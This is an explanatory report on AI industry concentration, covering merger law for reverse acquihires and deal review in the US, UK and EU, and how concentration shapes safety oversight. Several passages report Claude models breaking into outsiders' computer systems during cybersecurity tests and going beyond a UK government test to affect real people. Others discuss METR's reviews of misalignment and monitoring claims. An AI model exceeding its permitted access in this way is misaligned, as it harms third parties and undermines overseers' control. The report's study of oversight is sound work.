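A cloud partner can learn about a developer's technology, finances and customers in more detail than any outsider. For example, it may see which chips work best for a new training method and use this to improve its own chips or models. According to Kazimirov's summary of the report, the partnerships help the large companies learn from the technology and develop it while building it into their own products. An investor can therefore gain capability without hiring anyone or buying a controlling stake.

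The contracts also required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion on condition that the developer spends $3 billion of it on the company's cloud. If providing those services costs $1.8 billion, the investor gets a $4 billion stake for a net outlay of $2.8 billion, and also reports $3 billion in sales. A smaller cloud provider with lower prices can compete only for the remaining $1 billion.

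Finally, the staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch to another cloud. Some obstacles are contractual, such as a spending commitment that the developer still has to meet after it moves. The rest are technical. A developer that has adapted its training software to Amazon's or Google's chips may need months of engineering to get the same performance elsewhere.

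These costs have not tied the leading developers to a single supplier. Kazimirov notes that four days after the FTC published the report, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in return for a right of first refusal. That November, OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion on Amazon's cloud. But a startup that depends on one investor for most of its computing power has much less room to bargain or to pay for duplicate engineering work than a developer with billions in revenue.

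In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, a company that is trying to overtake it, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic keeps full possession of its models and data. After the first three months, either side may end the contract with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX told investors that it could move the capacity back to its own projects if needed.

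## How competition authorities review AI deals

A competition authority must establish that a deal is a merger and is large enough to review before it can assess whether the deal harms competition. A full purchase is plainly a merger, but a reverse acquihire leaves the startup legally independent, and American, British and European law each treat it differently.

### The American rules

In the United States, the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large purchase of shares or assets. The companies must then wait, usually 30 days, and the agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents. The notification threshold, which rises most years, was $119.5 million when Microsoft made its deal with Inflection in March 2024, and $133.9 million in 2026. Microsoft paid $650 million and did not notify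 the agencies, though it would have had to if it had bought the whole company for that price.

*When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) explains why such deals have avoided merger notification. The notification threshold applies only to shares and assets, and the agencies have not treated employees who change jobs as either. They do treat an exclusive licence as an asset, because the buyer can stop everyone else from using the technology, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google took non-exclusive licences. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, but the shares it bought reportedly carried no votes, and purchases of non-voting shares are exempt.

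Companies may not structure a deal simply to avoid notification. Under a federal rule, the agencies disregard any arrangement made for this purpose and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In one case that Fridman describes, Toshiba sold the voting shares of a subsidiary to a company created for the deal for $900, and sold Canon a single non-voting share for $6 billion. That company held the subsidiary until Canon could take control. Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million in 2019 to settle the case.

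To use this rule against a reverse acquihire, the government would have to prove that the companies meant to avoid notification. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, an article in the American competition law newsletter Competition on the Merits, argues that most of the buyers would have chosen the same structure anyway because they wanted to hire the people quickly. But part of the speed comes from skipping the waiting period, as the article acknowledges, so it is hard to separate the wish to hire quickly from the wish to avoid notification.

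The government would also have to show that the deal was in substance a purchase of assets. Fridman argues that it could, because a startup's know-how is an asset. When the agencies make merging companies sell part of their business, the orders often include know-how in the sale. In a 2019 order about the food distributor US Foods, the FTC defined business information to include the unwritten knowledge of employees. Fridman reasons that if a company can sell such knowledge, another company can buy it.

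No court has decided whether that reasoning covers a reverse acquihire. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC extend its notification rules to certain transfers of drug patent rights, but it deferred to the agency's reading of the law, and the Supreme Court has since ended this kind of deference. Fridman proposes a new rule based on the price, the number of staff who move, and whether the buyer takes over the startup's former work. Microsoft's deal with Inflection would meet all three tests. Google's deal with Character.AI is less clear, since only about a quarter of the staff moved and the startup kept its product.

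### The American inquiries

Both agencies can investigate a deal and sue over it even if the companies did not have to notify them. The FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft and Inflection in 2024 but had published no findings by May 2026, according to Fridman. The agency also made informal inquiries about Amazon and Adept.

*Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reported that Justice Department officials had told Google they were examining whether it had structured its Character.AI deal to avoid review. The inquiry was still open in February 2026, according to a letter to both agencies from Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), who called several of these deals de facto mergers.

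The department's inquiry into Nvidia and Groq has gone further. Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq* notes that the companies did not file the deal for review. In a letter to Nvidia in March, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) asked for the terms and said the deal appeared structured to evade scrutiny. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) says the department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information by September, and puts the price at $17 billion, not the $20 billion in earlier reports. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia calls the deal an example of the American system working as designed.

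A fine for failing to notify would hardly deter a company of Nvidia's size. The maximum in 2025 was about $53,000 a day. If the violation began when Nvidia announced the deal on 24 December 2025, the maximum fine by 9 September 2026 would be about $13.7 million (259 days at $53,000), less than a thousandth of the deal's price.

On 16 January 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the agency would examine acquihires to make sure companies were not using them to get around merger review. The acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division later called such deals a "red flag". *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, from the centre-right policy institute American Action Forum, expects the FTC to begin by using its power to demand information from companies for an industry study. The agency could then issue guidance or change the merger notification form. A federal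 court in Texas has struck down the agency's last revision of that form as arbitrary. Ferguson's announcement did not change the law, so a buyer that only hires staff and takes a non-exclusive licence still has no clear duty to report the deal.

### Material influence and share of supply in Britain

British law covers a wider range of deals. A merger takes place when two "enterprises", which can be parts of businesses, cease to be distinct. The buyer doesn't need full control, only material influence, meaning the ability to significantly affect the other company's policy. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) usually presumes such influence above 25 per cent of the votes, and may find it at much lower levels if the investor also has a board seat or an important contract.

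The deal also has to be large enough. The CMA can review it if the target's annual turnover in the United Kingdom exceeds £100 million (£70 million before 2025). Few startups earn that much, so the share-of-supply test matters more for them. A deal meets this test if the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the country and the deal increases that share. For example, a company with 24 per cent of chatbot use would meet the test by taking over a startup with 2 per cent. A company with no chatbot would not meet it by buying the same startup, even if it had 90 per cent of a different market, because it would end up with only 2 per cent of chatbot use and its share of the other market would not change.

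Since 2025, the CMA has also been able to review deals between companies whose businesses don't overlap, if one company has a third of a UK market and UK turnover above £350 million and the other has a link to the UK. Companies don't have to notify the CMA of a deal, but it can open an investigation up to four months after the deal has closed and become public.

The CMA has applied these tests to the main AI partnerships:

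| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Merger, cleared in September 2024 | Inflection was not a strong competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | No power to review, September 2024 | Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined share were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | Not a merger, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Not a new merger, March 2025 | Microsoft's influence had not grown into control |

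In the Inflection case, the CMA concluded that the team and its know-how were at the core of the business, according to Pittock's article in ProMarket. It found that by taking almost the whole team together with a licence, Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting people individually, and had taken over part of an enterprise.

The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection put little competitive pressure on Microsoft. Inflection's chatbot had a very small share of British use and, unlike its rivals, had not shown lasting growth. The CMA needs to find only a realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition to investigate beyond this first stage, and it did not find one.

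Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, but the CMA could not review the deal because it did not meet the size tests. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence. It did consider influence in Google's case, where Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes and gave it no seat on the board.

Microsoft's case was more difficult. The CMA found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI with its first investment in 2019, too long ago to review, but an increase from material influence to control would count as a new merger. Microsoft appeared to have considerable power in November 2023, when it helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive days after the board had dismissed him. But after 15 months, the CMA concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's policy, partly because OpenAI had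 become less dependent on its computing power. It added that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. In the United States, the FTC (2025) covered the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in a staff report, without ruling on whether they are mergers.

### Europe after Illumina

European Union law defines a merger as a lasting change of control, which includes taking control of part of a business through a contract. Control means decisive influence, a higher standard than Britain's. The European Commission said in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI.

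The Commission considered the Inflection deal a merger. According to Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, a paper submitted to a conference, the Commission reasoned that the agreements gave Microsoft everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, while the remaining company moved to a different business. The Commission did not rule on whether hiring the team without a licence would have been enough to count as a merger.

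The European Commission could not review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Its merger thresholds require at least two of the companies to each have €100 million or more in EU turnover. The Commission had tried to review deals below this threshold by accepting referrals from national authorities that had no power to review the deals themselves. It blocked the American company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no European sales, this way. On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission may not accept such referrals. Seven countries had asked it to review the Microsoft and Inflection deal, and they withdrew their requests within about two weeks of the ruling.

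An EU country whose own law covers a deal can refer it to the European Commission. Some countries have therefore given their authorities the right to call in deals below the normal thresholds. Italy used this right in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software divides work among AI chips. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions that December, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

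Europe also has a way to learn of deals that are too small to require notification under merger rules. Under the Digital Markets Act, "gatekeepers" (very large platform companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) must tell the Commission about any planned merger with another digital company, whatever its turnover. The Commission passes the information to national authorities. But the duty applies only to mergers in the legal sense. After the Commission's statement on Inflection, a gatekeeper could hardly claim that taking over nearly a whole team and its technology is just recruitment, but it might still claim this about hiring 30 people out of 130. Nvidia is not a gatekeeper, so it would not have had to report its deal with Groq under this rule.

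Germany has a threshold based on price, which suits startup deals better than one based on revenue. A deal worth more than €400 million can require notification even if the target earns almost nothing, provided that it has substantial operations in Germany. In November 2024 the German authority called the Inflection deal a de facto takeover, because the startup's competitive potential moved with its staff and technology. The authority could not review the deal because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

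A national court or authority can also challenge a merger after it closes if the buyer already dominates the market. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2023 in a case about the French broadcasting company Towercast. Haekens doubts that the ruling will help authorities challenge AI deals. As she reads it, the authority must show that the only companies left in the market depend on the dominant one, but the large AI companies still compete with one another.

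The authorities that have ruled on the question agree that hiring a team can amount to a merger. In Europe, the main obstacle to reviewing such deals is the size of the target. In the United States, the price would easily have been high enough for review, but the form of the deal is an obstacle.

### Proving the loss of a future rival

Once an authority has the power to review a deal, it has to predict what would happen if the deal did not go ahead. For an established company, it can start from sales and prices, but a startup may have neither, and most startups never become serious rivals.

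Suppose a leading AI developer wants to buy a startup that has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a strong competitor. If it does, lower prices and better products will be worth $10 billion to consumers. The purchase will prevent this, but it will certainly save consumers $0.3 billion by combining the two companies' work. The expected harm is

0.10 × $10 billion = $1 billion,

which is $0.7 billion more than the savings. On these numbers, the authority should block the purchase. But a court that asks whether harm is more likely than not would allow it, because there is a 90 per cent chance that consumers lose nothing.

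If the court allowed ten such purchases, consumers would save $3 billion and could expect to lose one rival worth $10 billion. Nine of the ten decisions would look correct afterwards. An authority that weighs expected harm against savings should act whenever the startup's chance of success is above 3 per cent, but under the more-likely-than-not standard it can act only when that chance is above 50 per cent.

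American merger law seems to allow for small probabilities of harm to competition. The Clayton Act forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The Supreme Court has read this as a concern with probabilities, not certainties, according to an article from the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the states' chief law officers. In the American case against Illumina, a federal appeals court also accepted in 2023 that companies can compete in research before they have products to sell.

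Courts have often required authorities to show that the competition a deal would prevent was likely to occur. In July 2022 the FTC sued to stop Meta from buying Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app, arguing that Meta would otherwise have built its own. The judge required a probability "noticeably greater than fifty percent" that Meta would have done so, and ruled for Meta early in 2023. The possible new competitor in that case was the buyer, but a court could apply the same standard when it is the startup being bought. European courts also ask whether harm is more likely than not, as does the CMA in the second stage of its investigations. In 2019 a panel of experts led by the economist Jason Furman advised the British government to let the CMA weigh the size of a possible harm as well as its likelihood. Parliament did not adopt this advice when it changed the merger thresholds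 in 2024.

The strongest objection to using expected harm is that nobody knows the numbers needed to calculate it. If the startup's chance of success is 2 per cent instead of 10, the expected harm falls to $0.2 billion and the authority should allow the purchase, but few officials could tell the two cases apart. An authority that has to guess could block many useful deals, especially if it assumes a very large prize for every promising company.

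Courts have often preferred to risk allowing a harmful deal rather than blocking a harmless one, on the theory that new competitors will eventually correct the first mistake but nobody will correct the second. *Startup Acquisitions, Error Costs, and Antitrust Policy*, a law-review article, argues that this theory carries little weight when a dominant company buys startups, because the purchase may remove the likely new competitor.

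Evidence about a startup can narrow an authority's guesses about how it would have competed without the deal. The National Association of Attorneys General suggests looking at the startup's valuation, funding, technical abilities and plans, and at what the companies wrote about each other before the deal. For a frontier developer, an authority could also consider how far the developer lags behind the best model and how much money it has for its next training run. Inflection, for example, had a recent model but perhaps only enough money for one more generation.

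### Instagram and WhatsApp in hindsight

An authority could instead allow a deal and challenge it later if the startup proves important. The FTC tried this with Meta, then called Facebook. It reviewed and allowed the company's purchases of the photo app Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, then sued in December 2020 to undo them.

The FTC had unusually direct evidence of Mark Zuckerberg's intent in buying Instagram. According to its complaint, Meta's chief executive wrote before the purchase that "what we're really buying is time", and expected to gain a year or more before anyone else could reach the same scale.

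Judge James Boasberg nevertheless ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. The FTC had brought the case under monopoly law, so it had to prove that Meta still held a monopoly. It defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, in which Meta's main rival was Snapchat. Boasberg found that the apps had changed too much for this definition. Americans looked at posts from friends for only 17 per cent of the time they spent on Facebook and 7 per cent of the time they spent on Instagram. They mostly watched videos from strangers, as they do on TikTok and YouTube. Once he included those two in the market, Meta had no monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

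The ruling does not settle whether the purchases harmed competition when Meta made them. On its own, Instagram might have become a powerful rival by 2015, or it might have failed. TikTok's arrival several years later is not evidence for either outcome, and by 2025 nobody could observe how the market would have developed without the purchases.

Waiting for a trial before closing a deal would be especially hard in AI, where the best model has changed about every seven weeks since early 2024. By the time of the trial, the startup's technology would be obsolete and much of its staff would have left. *Competition on the Merits* argues that reverse acquihires let buyers close without that wait. The agencies can still sue after the deal closes, but judges then tend to ask for evidence of actual harm instead of a prediction.

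It is also unclear what a court could do if the government won. A judge can order a company to sell a factory or a subsidiary. Haekens asks whether founders would have to return to the startup they left, which would conflict with their freedom to choose an employer. Competition on the Merits describes these deals as easy to undo because the companies have not combined physical assets. That seems too optimistic, since the startup may have lost its investors and customers as well as its staff. A court could more easily cancel restrictions that keep the staff from leaving the buyer, or require the buyer to share the licensed technology.

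### When combined data count as a harm

A purchase can also harm competition by giving the buyer data that rivals need. Authorities have seldom acted on this concern, because they assess whether exclusive data would give the buyer a lasting advantage. When Facebook bought WhatsApp, the European Commission found that plenty of data useful for advertising would remain outside Facebook's control. When Apple bought the music-recognition app Shazam in 2018, the Commission found that Shazam's data were not unique. It cleared both deals without conditions.

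Google's $2.1 billion purchase of Fitbit, which made wristbands that record exercise, sleep and heart rate, is the main exception. Fitbit had a small share of the market for such devices. The Commission worried about Google's position in online advertising, where it already had far more data than its competitors. Adding health data would let Google target advertisements more precisely, and rivals could not easily obtain similar data. Advertisers might then have had fewer alternatives and paid higher prices.

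The Commission approved the deal in December 2020 after Google accepted conditions for ten years:

- Google may not use health data from European users of Fitbit and similar devices for advertising, and must store them separately from its advertising data.
- Users can refuse to let other Google services use these data.
- Other companies' health apps keep free access to Fitbit data if the user agrees.
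- Makers of rival devices keep the access they need to work with Android phones.

The Commission can extend the ban on advertising use for up to ten more years. An independent trustee monitors whether Google complies.

The Fitbit conditions keep the data out of one use, while the remedy in the American search case makes Google share data with rivals. Neither was designed to limit what a company learns by training AI models. Google can still use the Fitbit data to improve a health assistant if users agree. Removing what a model has learned from a dataset is much harder than deleting a copy of the dataset, so a condition on an AI deal would need to cover training from the start.

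The same reasoning gives different results for the AI deals. When SpaceX bought Cursor, it gained a large supply of programmers' corrections to AI-written code, but it trailed the leading developers, which collect similar data from their own coding tools. An authority would struggle to show that the purchase left rivals without a substitute. The concern would be stronger if a leading developer bought the only large source of some specialised data, such as scans of a rare disease.

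Meta's deal with Scale AI raised a different problem, because Meta could have learned what rival developers were ordering from Scale. The Commission had considered a similar risk when it reviewed Apple's purchase of Shazam, which could have helped Apple identify and approach customers of rival music services. Most of Scale's large customers avoided the risk by leaving.

### Whether to change the rules

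Haekens wants authorities to be able to intervene before the large companies form an oligopoly. She says turnover thresholds leave the most important AI purchases unreviewed, and cites research finding that authorities investigated only 4 per cent of acquisitions by the five largest technology companies between 2019 and 2025. She points to possible models in Germany and Austria, which have thresholds based on the price of the deal, and in Spain and Portugal, which have thresholds based on market share.

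Haekens also suspects that the Commission presumes a deal is harmless if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the buyer's market share, which would protect almost any purchase of a startup. She cites Microsoft's purchases of Skype and the games company Activision, and Google's purchase of Fitbit. But the Commission attached conditions to the Activision and Fitbit deals, so a small increase in share evidently did not end its review.

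Pittock thinks wider review would not be enough, because the authorities would still misunderstand what the buyer had gained. Competition law is generally more lenient towards a company that buys from a supplier than towards one that buys a competitor, and it treats hiring as buying labour from a supplier. That makes sense in most industries, since a carmaker that loses an engineer still has its factories and dealers. But in frontier AI, Pittock argues, the research team can be the whole competitor, so hiring all of it removes a rival.

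This argument explains the CMA's approach to Inflection well, but it overstates how easily a good team can buy computing power and data. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had strong teams and still struggled to pay for the next generation of models. A team that can't afford to train a model is not a complete competitor, although it might become one with a new investor.

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally opposes broader competition enforcement, defends the existing rules. Its *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories* accepts that acquihires can harm competition, but disputes that they are inherently harmful, that companies design them to escape review, and that authorities need new powers to deal with them. Its *Acquihires and Antitrust* adds that the effects of moving talent are usually too brief to count as a change in market structure,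 since founders can leave again, and that the deals preserve workers' freedom to change jobs.

Staff records from earlier technology acquisitions support part of this, since about half of the acquired employees left within three years. Pittock replies that their departure does not bring back the startup, its funding or the experiments it would have run. Both points can be true, because departing employees spread their knowledge again, but there is one fewer independent developer in the meantime.

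The existing rules also worked better in some places than ICLE's critics suggest. The CMA examined the Inflection deal's effect on competition and found little. Haekens writes instead that the CMA, like the Commission and the German authority, made no in-depth assessment because the deal fell below the thresholds. The British rules were flexible enough to cover a new kind of deal without a change in the law. This example does less to defend the American rules, under which the FTC had published nothing two years after opening its investigation.

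The American Action Forum is more concerned that blocking sales will leave startups short of funding. It cites research that found American agencies challenged five startup acquisitions from 2011 to 2019 (2 per cent of all their merger challenges) and 14 from 2020 to 2023 (15.2 per cent). The Forum suggests that stricter enforcement drove companies towards reverse acquihires, and Ferguson has said much the same. Competition on the Merits doubts this, arguing that the Biden administration's record on startups differed little from that of earlier administrations.

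The earlier example shows roughly how far funding would have to fall before blocking acquisitions harmed consumers. Suppose investors would fund 100 startups like the one described if large companies were allowed to buy them. If the authority allows every purchase, consumers save $30 billion. If it blocks them all, each startup that investors still fund is worth $1 billion to consumers on average, so blocking is better if they still fund more than 30. If each startup had only a 2 per cent chance of success, it would be worth just $0.2 billion as an independent company, and blocking would be worse even if investors still funded all 100. The case for strict enforcement is therefore much stronger for a few promising rivals than for startups in general.

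Reverse acquihires can themselves discourage investment. In *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Siegel Singh argues that they weaken the usual startup bargain, in which employees accept lower pay and more risk for a share of the proceeds if someone buys the company. If the founders can leave with a few colleagues and a large payment, the others may get little, and good engineers will prefer a safe job at a large company. Investors may also miss the rare huge gains that make up for their many losses. A rule that made full purchases easier and reverse acquihires harder could address this, but it would also help the largest companies buy more startups.

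Requiring notification would be less drastic than blocking deals, since most notified mergers go ahead. It would let the agencies see internal documents while the startup still existed and evidence of its prospects was fresh. The main drawback would be delay. Thirty days is a long time for a startup that is running out of money, and for a buyer in a field as fast-moving as AI.

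## What concentration does to safety oversight

Merger review protects competition, and competition authorities have no mandate to consider whether a deal makes dangerous AI harder to control. That falls to safety oversight, which means determining whether a company's models could cause serious harm and getting the company to act on the findings. Governments and outside evaluators do some of this work, but developers do most of it themselves.

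### Why a small number of developers helps

Overseers need fewer skilled people when there are fewer developers. In October 2026, six evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began working inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). At six people per company, three frontier developers would need 18 evaluators and a dozen would need 72. One organisation can also compare companies when there are only a few to cover. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a single team assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

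Large developers can also pay for safety work that a startup could not, though they may spend the money on other things. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

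Rules are easier to enforce when officials know who must follow them. Axios reports that in October a new federal task force announced that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. Officials can check on a handful of large companies by telephone, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

All these advantages depend on the followers staying behind. An open-weight model matched the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview within five months, so strict oversight of the leaders alone may delay a dangerous capability by less than half a year.

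### Laws that apply only to the largest developers

Three frontier safety laws rely on concentration by exempting everyone below a certain size:

| Law | Computing power used in training | Annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | Above 10^25 operations | No minimum | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million for the full duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
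| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every training token. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

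By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold, from perhaps a dozen developers. The state laws cover fewer developers. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all exceed the revenue limit, so about ten developers could face the full duties. The number may be lower, because some of these ten may not have trained a large enough model. This is hard to confirm because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

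A fixed threshold covers more companies every year. If developers keep increasing their computing power 4.1-fold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power will reach any given threshold about 20 months after the leader does. But the computing power needed for a given capability is also falling. If it falls 16-fold a year, the low end of MIRI's estimate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations a year later with about 6 × 10^24, which is below all three thresholds. Computing thresholds are therefore much better at identifying the first developers to reach a dangerous capability than at identifying those who follow. The revenue limits widen this gap, since a startup can be close to the frontier long before it earns $500 million.

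### What METR could and could not confirm

Critics of concentration start from the fact that overseers get most of their information from the companies they oversee. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a well-documented example.

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

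On 20 October, METR published its review of this case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or training established that the risk was low, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

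Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples left out of the public version persuaded them that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A less cooperative company could have kept both the examples and the criticism from the public.

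Evaluators depend less on the company when they assess what a model can do. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and there were no public reports of such automation. Outsiders have no comparable way to test a company's internal monitoring or an unreleased model.

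METR had much better access for its next assessment, but the public saw less of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

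One difference between the public and private versions of the report was their estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the speedup at "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version said it had plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It was accurate to describe that figure as less than 2, but "about 2" would have told the public more.

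Concentration is only partly to blame for this secrecy. Anthropic redacted evidence partly because it has rivals. A company without rivals would still have other reasons to do so, such as avoiding embarrassment and keeping useful details from criminals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges adds that METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies and share a building with some of their employees, which could disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. Under terms announced a month later, Anthropic can no longer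 veto METR's conclusions, which removes one source of dependence, but it can still send METR away, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

Even so, outside evaluations have helped uncover problems that Anthropic missed. Anthropic discovered one of its hacking incidents, which its first search had missed, only while assembling records to share with METR. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another problem, which the British government's AI Security Institute found in its own tests. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published this in August, and Anthropic then investigated. A government that can run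 such tests doesn't have to rely on the developer for results, though it still needs the developer to provide access to the model.

### The FTC's investigation

A government can also compel companies to hand over documents. On 30 September 2026, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, describes the investigation as the first major American regulatory action since reports of AI systems going rogue. The confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

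An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the investigation concerns possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). That law covers unfair or deceptive conduct, such as misleading customers about a product's safety. The reported scope does not include mergers or market power, and the agency is not deciding whether frontier models are safe enough to build.

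On 14 October the FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reports that it asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and make senior executives testify.

These powers weaken the argument that overseers see only what companies choose to share. If a company tells customers that a model is safe while its engineers write that it isn't, the FTC can obtain both statements. But if a company openly says that its model is risky, the agency has much weaker grounds to act under a law against deception. The investigation could also make voluntary oversight harder. METR holds information that Anthropic gave it in confidence, and companies may share less with evaluators if the government can demand the evaluators' files.

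### Influence over the rules

A small group of large companies has more reason to lobby than a large group of small ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost the industry $3 billion a year. If three developers shared that cost equally, each would save $1 billion a year by defeating the rule and might pay for a lobbying campaign alone. If a hundred shared it, each would save $30 million a year and might leave the lobbying to others.

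A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in autumn 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, also objected that the bill would make it very hard for the federal government to block a developer's system.

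Amodei replied that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one California adopted. If so, corporate influence does not always weaken regulation. But this is an uneasy defence of concentration, because the public then depends on which companies have influence and what they want. Legislators can reduce this dependence by hiring their own experts, but they will still need technical advice from people who build frontier models, most of whom work for a few companies.

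A company may also become too important to restrain. If most hospitals in a country relied on one developer's model, a regulator that found a dangerous fault would hesitate to suspend the model. If similar models were available, the hospitals could switch. Such alternatives exist today because several developers have similarly capable models and many business customers can change suppliers. Keeping at least a few developers would preserve this option, but only if none pulled far ahead. The FTC's willingness to investigate two of the leading developers is some evidence that they can still be restrained, although demanding documents is much easier than suspending a product.

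### Shared flaws and independent checks

When many people use the same model, they are all exposed to the same flaws. At the end of 2023, products running on OpenAI's models accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, according to Korinek and Vipra.

Whether more developers would be safer depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance per year of releasing a model with a severe flaw. Compare one developer that serves everyone with ten that each serve a tenth of users and make their mistakes independently:

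| | One developer | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of users exposed | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that at least half of users are exposed | 10% | 0.2% |
| Chance of at least one flawed model | 10% | 65% |

Ten developers are safer than one for ordinary faults, such as bad medical advice, because a fault is very unlikely to affect everyone at once. But one developer is safer if a single flawed model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Much of the disagreement about concentration and safety arises because some people have the first kind of harm in mind and others the second.

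In practice, developers' mistakes are not independent. Many train on the same web text, some train on each other's outputs, and they can share suppliers. All four hacking incidents that Anthropic described happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected them to the open internet. Ten developers that used this partner could all have had the same problem. On the other hand, a single developer might be more careful than ten small ones, in which case 10 per cent would be too high for it.

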